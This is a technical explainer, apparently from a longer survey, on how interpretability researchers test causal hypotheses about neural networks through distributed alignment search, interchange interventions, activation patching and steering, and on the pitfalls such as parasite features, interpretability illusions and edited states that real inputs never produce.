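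$$h_1 = S + x_3, \qquad h_2 = S - x_3,$$

and outputs $h_1$. The base input gives $(6, 0)$ and the source gives $(15, 3)$. Copying $h_1$ makes the network answer 15 and copying $h_2$ leaves the answer at 6, so neither neuron behaves like $S$. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces the coordinates $\sqrt2\,S$ and $-\sqrt2\,x_3$, and now $S$ has an axis to itself.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. Let $a_b$ and $a_s$ be the activation vectors for the base and the source, $R$ the rotation, and $P$ the operation that keeps the coordinates assigned to $S$ and sets the others to zero. The patched state is

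$$\tilde a = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R\,a_b + P\,R\,a_s\big),$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. In the example, the rotated base is $\sqrt2\,(3, -3)$ and the rotated source is $\sqrt2\,(9, -6)$. Taking the first coordinate from the source gives $\sqrt2\,(9, -3)$, and rotating back gives $(12, 6)$. The network outputs 12.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the simpler model, then choose a layer of the network and how many rotated coordinates to assign to $S$.
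2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and use the simpler model to compute the answer that each swap should produce.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation and form the patched state for each pair.
4. Run the rest of the network from the patched state and measure the cross-entropy between its output and the simpler model's answer.
5. Adjust the rotation to reduce that error, leaving all the network's weights frozen, and repeat.
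6. Calculate IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The rotation is one kind of alignment map. Any reversible function $\phi$ could replace $R$ in the formula, and the choice matters a great deal.

### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a puzzle from developmental psychology. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. They trained a small three-layer network to solve it perfectly, then tested three hypotheses about its intermediate variables.

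| Hypothesised variables | Best alignment to groups of neurons | DAS, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 73% | 100% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 64% | 99% |
| Which object comes first | 54% | 55% |

All three simpler models solve the puzzle, so the network's answers alone could not have distinguished them. For the hypothesis with both pairs, IIA was highest in the first layer and fell to at most 67% in the second and 53% in the third. Geiger and colleagues took the best of three runs and measured IIA on the training pairs, so these figures show how well a rotation can fit the training data more than how well it generalizes.

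In the other task, BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but a negation reverses the direction. The simpler model has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS reached 100% in BERT's ninth layer.

A second rotation, fitted inside the coordinates that DAS had found, tested what those coordinates contained. In BERT, the apparent "taxi implies car" variable split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT was storing the two words separately, like a network that stores 4 and 5 instead of their sum, 9. The same test on the puzzle network scored about 50%, no better than chance, so that network seemed to store whether the objects matched without storing the objects themselves.

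DAS is still in use. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes it as locating a variable of an algorithm in a small subspace of an activation vector. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that high IIA "means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented".

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

That reading depends on the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, as long as edits use only values that come from real inputs. The theorem makes five assumptions:

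- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

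The theorem doesn't apply to the two-neuron network above because the network breaks the second assumption. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give the state $(6, 0)$, so no map can recover the first digit from that state. Large language models lose much less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely satisfy this assumption when their weights are random real numbers.

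The proof builds the map layer by layer. At the layer meant to hold $S$, it gives every real state its own code number and writes a version of that code into every coordinate. In a simplified example with one coordinate assigned to $S$ and one spare, (1, 2, 3) becomes (0.123, 0.123) and (4, 5, 6) becomes (0.456, 0.456). Replacing the first pair's $S$ coordinate with the second's then produces the mismatched pair (0.456, 0.123).

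No real input produces a mismatched pair, so the map can send it back to any network state not already taken. We can read from the pair that $S$ should be 9 and $x_3$ should be 3, so we choose a state from which the network outputs 12. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. There are uncountably many of them, and the codes occupy only countably many states, so at least one is always free. Repeating this for every mismatched pair gives an IIA of 100%.

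In this construction, the map does all the adding by acting as an enormous lookup table, so the result doesn't depend on how the network itself adds. Every mismatched pair also becomes a divergent state.

Existence proofs like this one don't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as non-linear maps. On the matching puzzle, these maps reached near-perfect IIA in all three layers, which removed the earlier evidence that the variables were easier to find in the first layer. IIA exceeded 80% even when the puzzle network had random weights.

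They also tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text stops before naming the person Kristi gives it to. The correct next word is "Juana". The simpler model has one variable, which records whether the second half mentions the two people in the same order as the first. Changing it should switch the answer to the other person. With a non-linear map, IIA was 100% even in models with random weights, which had learned nothing about English. The theorem does not cover these models, because they fail the task.

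Philosophers faced a similar problem earlier, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping relates their states, then almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers developed the usual reply, that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect. Sutter and colleagues' maps meet a causal requirement, since patched runs give the predicted answers, but the result is still trivial. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations and argue that generalisation and prediction should guide questions about implementation.

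Sutter and colleagues call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find any variable in any network.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

The proof fails if the map is again restricted to rotations, because a rotation can't give each mismatched pair its own destination. The restriction also made a difference in the experiments. As the largest Pythia model learned to identify indirect objects, IIA with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. With the eight-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly 100% throughout training.

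It is unclear how many real representations the restriction excludes. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear representation. Other researchers have found numbers arranged in a helix and days of the week in a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can still isolate the variable by assigning it two coordinates. There are clear non-linear cases in smaller recurrent networks.

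In November 2026, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues) raised a more serious objection by showing that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Such a map needs one direction that distinguishes two kinds of input and another that changes the output, and it can link the two even if the network never does.

Suppose $g$ is $-1$ for "the man" and $+1$ for "the woman", while $n$ controls the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for both. Now test the false hypothesis that gender determines the number of the verb, with "is" for men and "are" for women. Use the coordinates

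$$u = g + n, \qquad v = g,$$

so that $n = u - v$. "The woman" has $u = 0$, and "the man" has $v = -1$. Copying $u$ from "the woman" into "the man" makes $n = 0 - (-1) = 1$, and the verb becomes "are". Copying in the other direction gives $n = -3$, and the verb stays "is". The false hypothesis predicts the output correctly both times, although the network chooses the verb from $n$ alone.

A rotation is less flexible because its axes must stay perpendicular. In this example, the best rotation raises $n$ only to 0, the boundary between the verbs. But if $g$ were $-2$ and $+2$, a 45-degree rotation would raise $n$ to 1 and pass the test. The theorems show that linear maps can find a parasite feature if the two kinds of input are far enough apart and each is tightly clustered, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions.

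Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this gender rule in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map on only two coordinates. A rotation alone had a weaker effect. Because the rule is implausible, they also tested a plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for whether to carry a one. Changing the carry in $27 + 64$ should turn 91 into 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found it with the slightly more flexible map.

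Several results suggest that the network did not really use the carry variable, even though editing it changed the answer. The researchers moved activations to many points in the plane that the map had found and recorded the answers. Inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. In contrast, the network really does use the grammatical number of the subject, and for that variable the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their usual verbs. With the same kind of map, editing the carry could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying.

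Finally, they removed the plane from Llama's activations. Its accuracy on additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The loss may be small because other parts of the network compensated for the removal. Llama may still have a carry variable elsewhere, possibly in a non-linear form.

Such a combination is not necessarily spurious. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a patch is misleading if it reads a variable from a direction that has no effect on the output. The three-digit network seems to be an example, since its output is $h_1$ and the patch also uses $h_2$. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same network one activation for $S$ and one for $x_3$, which its last layer adds. Wu and colleagues similarly replied in 2024 that using a direction without an effect is not wrong in itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore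 base their objection on whether the two directions are causally unrelated, which they admit is hard to define inside a network.

### Complexity, new inputs and random networks

Researchers could allow non-linear maps but penalise complicated ones. In the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers eventually reached 100% IIA during training, while the randomly initialised version needed maps with more layers. Training had evidently made the variable easier to reach. The penalty is hard to choose because no theory specifies how many points of IIA to deduct for an extra layer. Researchers who use probes argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it. Reporting IIA for a range of maps, from rotations upwards, and showing how it changes for each map during training would probably be most informative.

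Testing on new inputs rules out a lookup table, which has no entries for them. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map's IIA on the indirect object task was low. But the maps that scored 100% on random models were also tested on held-out prompts. How much the test inputs differ from the training inputs therefore matters more than whether they were held out, and a convincing test changes something the map could have memorised, such as the names.

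Parasite features can pass this test, because a direction that separates men from women will usually separate them in new sentences too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used held-out data to measure the strong effects they reported.

Another option is to run the same search on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues for this. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Finding an algorithm in a random network, which is known to contain none, would be the same kind of error.

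Geiger and colleagues had already included such a check in 2023. On the matching puzzle, rotations did no better than chance in small random networks, but IIA rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the input. A bigger network has more accidental structure to search through, so the random network should be the same size as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues also suggest partly trained networks and networks with a single block of random weights, which help show where a result comes from.

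With the eight-layer map, the trained and random Pythia models both score about 100%, so the trained model's score is no evidence about what it learned. Comparing trained and random models is less likely to expose a parasite feature, because such a feature can rely on directions that training created for other purposes.

A better control for the map's flexibility is to keep the trained network and change the hypothesis. A researcher who has found a carry variable can fit the same kind of map to a rule that no competent network would follow, such as "subtract 7 if there is a carry". If the absurd rule scores as well as the sensible one, the original score is evidence only that the map is flexible enough to produce it.

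### What a high score supports

Sutter, Yao and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network. A low score does not rule out a match, because the search may have failed to find one. In the matching puzzle, non-linear maps scored about 50% for the identity of the first object, although further tests suggested that the network's state contained this information.

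How much a high score supports depends on the restrictions:

| Restriction | What a high IIA supports | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Any reversible map | The state contains enough information to work out the answer, and later layers can output it | A lookup table |
| Linear map or rotation | Changing a fixed set of directions changes the output as predicted | A link between directions that the network uses separately |
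| Simple map, with a penalty for complexity | The variable is easy to reach from the activations | A simple parasite, or a penalty that happens to favour the hypothesis |
| Inputs of a new kind | The map has found a pattern that extends beyond its training pairs | A parasite whose directions are equally general |
| Higher score than a random network of the same size | Training created structure that the map exploits | Structure that training created for another purpose |
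| Higher score than absurd hypotheses in the same network | The map is not flexible enough to fit any rule | A different sensible algorithm that predicts the same outputs |

The restrictions work best together. If a rotation succeeds on new kinds of input and beats both controls, that is good evidence that an edit along it will affect the output as the hypothesised variable would. It is harder to say where the network stores that variable because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the same two causal models can have more than one alignment map between them.

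Someone who only wants to control the output may not need to know whether the edit matches a variable in a causal model. The map found in Llama can raise or lower the tens digit of a sum, and it would be useful for that even though Llama adds almost as well without the plane the map edits.

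## Edits with a larger effect than the network's own

Directions found with distributed alignment search (DAS) often change a network's output more than copying its whole state from one run into another, even though each direction is only part of that state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that on the CausalGym grammar tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, which involves no training. The extra effect may come from how researchers trained the direction, but they usually take a larger effect as stronger evidence that a method has found the concept.

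### A route that real inputs never use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a patch can give the right output by the wrong route. Their network has three hidden units and simply outputs its input $x$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input, although setting it to another value would change the output. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

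Take a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, which give the states $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Copying $h_3$ from the source makes the network output 5, as it should. Now patch along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$\tilde a = a_b + \big(v \cdot (a_s - a_b)\big)\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, although $h_3$ still holds the 1 from the base input. The patch took the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which the output doesn't depend on, and added half of it to $h_2$, which changed the output. This happens for every pair of inputs, so the patched direction would have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Like a parasite feature, the patched direction links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that changes the output.

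Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The task was again indirect object identification. If Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a bottle of milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier researchers had found that attention heads, which move information between words, do this in two steps. Heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of 3,072 units that processes each position in the text separately, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

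They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then patched each direction between prompts that had the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

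| Place | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Copying the MLP's whole state made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying one learned direction of that state removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions inside it can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. The residual stream direction passed the same test, and they regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

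They also repeated the MLP experiment with random weights, and DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore seems to depend less on what the MLP has learned than on its position between heads that pass a signal to each other.

The same mechanism may explain an earlier finding that a small change to one layer's weights can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even if the layer doesn't seem to store the tower's location. Makelov and colleagues closely imitated such weight edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the activation changes had almost no effect. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

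### Whether these effects are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, arguing that the test for illusions would also classify $h_3$ as an illusion, although $h_3$ is the unit that actually carries the input. The part of $h_3$'s direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, with only 20% of the original effect.

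That figure depends on the vector being shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, restores the output to 5. The suspect direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so the effective part of either direction points along $(0, 2, 1)$. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

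Their broader argument is that a network has no preferred set of axes. If we describe the three-unit network with axes along $(1, 1, 0)$, $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $h_3$, it computes

$$y = x - x + x.$$

On this description, the input has three routes to the output, two of which cancel, and the suspect patch changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues had considered this interpretation and thought it unlikely for real models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating heads, including MLPs with random weights, would need strong routes that cancel almost exactly. They also pointed out that changing the axes this way in GPT-2 would mix the MLP with the residual stream, and that different components of a model seem to do different jobs.

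Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. The metric in the table can exaggerate an edit's effect, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads share this signal, so no component needs to change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' objection is a fair warning about the metric, but it doesn't explain why one direction affected it so much more than the whole MLP did.

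Their criticism of another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Any direction that produces the source's answer would pass that test, even if it fails for other facts.

Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, is an author of both their reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Both sides can be right about different questions. The dormant route exists, and an edit can use it, but it does not help explain how the network answers real inputs, because none of them produces a state like $(3, 2, 1)$.

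### How the parts add up to the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz leave the word "illusion" aside and ask how much of a learned effect whole-state patching also produces. Let $\Delta = a_s - a_b$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the change in the output per unit of change in each activation. To first order, meaning that the output responds in a straight line, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

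$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to $d$, and the second is how far apart the two inputs are along $d$. Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of copying the whole state. The three-unit network is exactly linear, so the rule holds exactly there:

| What the patch copies | Patched state | Output | Change in output |
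|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |

The three directions contribute $4 + 4 - 4 = 4$ in total. Likewise, if one part has three times the effect of the whole, the rest must contribute minus two times the whole's effect.

A negative contribution can arise even if the network has no mechanism opposing the concept. In the example, patching along $(1, 1, 0)$ raises $h_2$ to 2 and patching along $(1, -1, 0)$ lowers it to −2, but copying the whole state leaves it at 0, so the second patch only undoes a change that the first one introduced.

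A direction has a large effect if the inputs differ along it and the output also responds to it. For a single pair of inputs, the best compromise lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$. If the angle between them is $\theta$ and the whole state has a positive effect, the largest possible effect of one direction is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

times that of the whole state. This is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and 3.4 times at 80. In the three-unit network the angle is about 72 degrees, and the best direction changes the output by 8.3. The network then outputs 9.3 for a source input of 5.

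DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. If whole-state patching gives that answer a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.105. A direction that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of only 0.010, so minimising the loss favours that direction even though the network's own state produces only 90%.

### Changing only the training objective

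Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks that covered grammar, sentiment, facts and identifying the right name. They measured how far each patch shifted the model's preference from the base's answer toward the source's.

They started at the last state before the output. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect, $T$.

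In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task, some single direction had a larger effect than $T$. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of these, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ depending on the model. When DAS was instead trained from the same initial directions to minimise the squared difference between its effect and $T$, its effect differed from $T$ by a median of only 3%. Since the network and the starting points were the same, this is strong evidence that the cross-entropy objective produced the excess.

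The theory also predicted how large the excess could be. On tasks with two possible answers, the typical angle was about 80 degrees. Predictions of the largest possible effect, based on this angle measured before training, had a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, except in a model that caps its output scores.

Most of the exceptions also fit the explanation. In 27 of the 28 cases where DAS did not exceed $T$ although some direction could, the base's answer was "ever", to which the model already assigned a very low probability. Lowering that probability further would have increased the measured effect but hardly reduced the cross-entropy.

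An edit might also have a larger effect because it leaves out a second concept that partly cancels the first. For example, some of the grammar tasks replaced "senators" with "minister", which changes the noun as well as its number. Whole-state patching copies both changes, so it might have a smaller effect than a direction that isolates number. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations of model and task.

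Testing on new sentences doesn't remove the excess either, because the same direction can have too large an effect on all of them. On new sentence templates for the task with two names, DAS exceeded $T$ in all 13 models tested.

### Effects where the network shows almost none

Information in a network can bypass any one place, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of whole-state patching separately at each word and layer. In the six smallest models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

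At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output in the intended direction but whole-state patching had no significant effect in that direction, even when it also copied one other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 4% of $T$), but one in ten was above 43%. A map of where DAS succeeds would therefore include many places that contribute little or nothing on these inputs.

Much of the excess came through attention. When a model computes its answer at the last word, attention weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier word. A learned patch can raise the weight on a word that would otherwise get little attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this by holding all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. This removed 58% of the total excess, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. Grant and colleagues (2026) had also found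 that edits can activate hidden pathways.

The training target mattered here too. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match $T$, its effect was still too large at most places, because each place normally contributes only part of $T$. When they trained it to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, it came close.

### Rereading the benchmark scores

CausalGym ranks methods by the size of their effects, which favors methods trained to produce large ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz recalculated its results in six models and compared DAS with whole-state patching at the same places. DAS's effects exceeded the network's own by enough to account for its entire lead over whole-state patching, so the lead doesn't show that DAS found better places to intervene.

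They also found that the benchmark's released code swaps the word positions of the base and source sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected the code and reran five model sizes, DAS still outperformed whole-state patching on all 19 tasks at every size.

As its own control, CausalGym subtracts a method's score on a version of the task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task. By that measure, DAS did no better than whole-state patching on the typical task at seven of the nine model sizes. This fits the view that DAS's advantage comes from its training.

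However, not every published excess is reliable. Tigges and colleagues reported that editing a sentiment direction had 109.8% of the effect of editing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz later got 114.7% with the same code and model, but with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%. The method uses fewer than 30 test prompts per model, so the excess over 100% could be chance.

Benchmarks that count correct answers can fail to detect when an edit's effect is larger than the network's own. If patching the whole state already produces the source's answer every time, an edit along a single direction with three times that effect gets the same perfect score.

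### Reporting a learned effect beside the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or combined with one other part of the sentence, whichever contributes more. Include the uncertainty.
2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
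3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention weights held fixed. All of this takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Effects are in multiples of $T$.

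| Place | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | Share of DAS effect that runs through attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The check would flag Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction, since patching the whole MLP had an effect of −8%. But it would also flag their residual stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues had good reasons to consider faithful. And it would not flag the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ in their three-unit network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that the check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one.

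A clean edit can also have a larger effect than copying the whole state when the two inputs differ in more than one concept. In the cholesterol example, raising both HDL and LDL from low to high changes the risk of heart disease from 40% to 30%, while raising LDL alone changes it to 80%. An edit that isolated LDL perfectly would have a much larger effect than copying both values. The comparison is most informative when the two inputs differ only in the concept under study, as in the sentences where only the noun's number changed.

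The cholesterol figures also show that the addition rule holds only to first order. Raising LDL alone adds 40 points to the risk, and raising HDL alone removes 30. Raising both removes 10 points, although the rule predicts that it will add 10.

At the last state before the output, such errors were usually small, and the predicted effect of the whole state was typically within 4% of the true one. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which caps its output scores. The best direction's effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of its 71 tasks, but never after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the cap. Inside the networks the theory was much less accurate, and DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. The reporting check still works there because it compares measured effects and doesn't rely on the theory.

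The measured reference copies at most two parts of the sentence at once, so it can miss an effect that needs three. The addition rule covers only patches along perpendicular directions, and it may not hold for methods that split a state into non-linear features.

These experiments tested patching, not steering. If the inputs differ mainly along the direction between two groups' average activations, patching along that direction has, to first order, about the same effect as copying the whole state. Many steering vectors are differences of this kind, but users choose how strongly to apply them, so steering can still push a model much further than any real input would. Edits trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route that the model does not normally use and leave the original route intact. Testing for that would require a reference for steering and for deleting activations,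 comparable to whole-state patching, which Tanyel and Ayvaz leave to future work.

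## Edits that put the network in states it never reaches

Steering can push an activation well beyond anything a real input produces, and training did not determine how the later layers respond to such activations. Patching can also do this, even though every number it copies comes from a real run.

### How two real states make an unreal one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how this happens with a simple picture. Suppose a network's state has two coordinates, and the states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

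$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt2\,r \approx 1.41\,r.$$

The patched state is therefore divergent, meaning that it lies outside the range of real states for the class it is supposed to represent.

If two states are drawn evenly from the disc, a patch lands outside it about 9% of the time. If the states instead form a thin ring, as the days of the week roughly do in some language models, nearly every patch lands outside the ring.

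Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that patching is guaranteed to stay within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. A convex set (one with no dents or holes) meets this condition only if it is a box aligned with the axes.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far edited states diverge from real ones in language models for three common methods. The methods were adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search (DAS). The main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the edited states were further from real states than a comparison set of real states was. The researchers stress that this does not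 make the methods invalid.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions were from real activations. They used the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between reconstructed and real activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real activations. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the distances were 1.99 and 0.22. These tests didn't include any attempt to change a concept, so reconstruction alone moved the states.

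Distance alone does not show whether an edit's effect is an artefact. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a patching experiment at two neighbouring positions in the text. Before the patch, the activations at both positions had drifted about equally from those in a clean run, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. Yet patching one position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the other restored none. General disruption would not explain that difference. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses another control, which adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vectors change the output just as much, the effect cannot be attributed to the chosen direction.

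### Divergence that later layers ignore

An edit that puts the network in a state it never normally reaches is harmless if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, every input gives $h_1$ and $h_3$ the same value. Copying only $h_1$ from a run on an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 gives $(5, 0, 1)$, which no input produces. The output is still 1, because $h_1$ doesn't affect it.

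Grant and colleagues state the condition as follows. Let $\psi$ be the computation after the edit and $X$ the set of states under consideration. A change $v$ is harmless to $\psi$ if

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

The same change can still undermine a more detailed claim. If a layer adds two activations, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. This edit is harmless if the claim is about the sum, but not if it is about how much each activation contributes. A researcher may make such an edit on purpose, to check that the network ignores a direction.

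Their proposed test finds the real states nearest to the edited one, fits a flat surface through them, and takes the gap between the edited state and this surface as $v$. It then adds $v$ to a range of real states and flags the edit if the output changes by more than a chosen tolerance. The test only approximates harmlessness, because it may miss states where adding $v$ changes the output.

### A flip through a silent unit

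A divergent state can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs but affects the output after an edit. The patch along $(1, 1, 0)$ in the three-unit network did this by activating the dormant unit $h_2$. Grant and colleagues give an example with an ordinary steering vector.

Their network takes a state with four coordinates and computes three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
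u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Real inputs produce only two states for each class.

To turn B into A, a researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the difference to each B state:

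$$(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0) - (0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0.5) = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5).$$

| State | Coordinates | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
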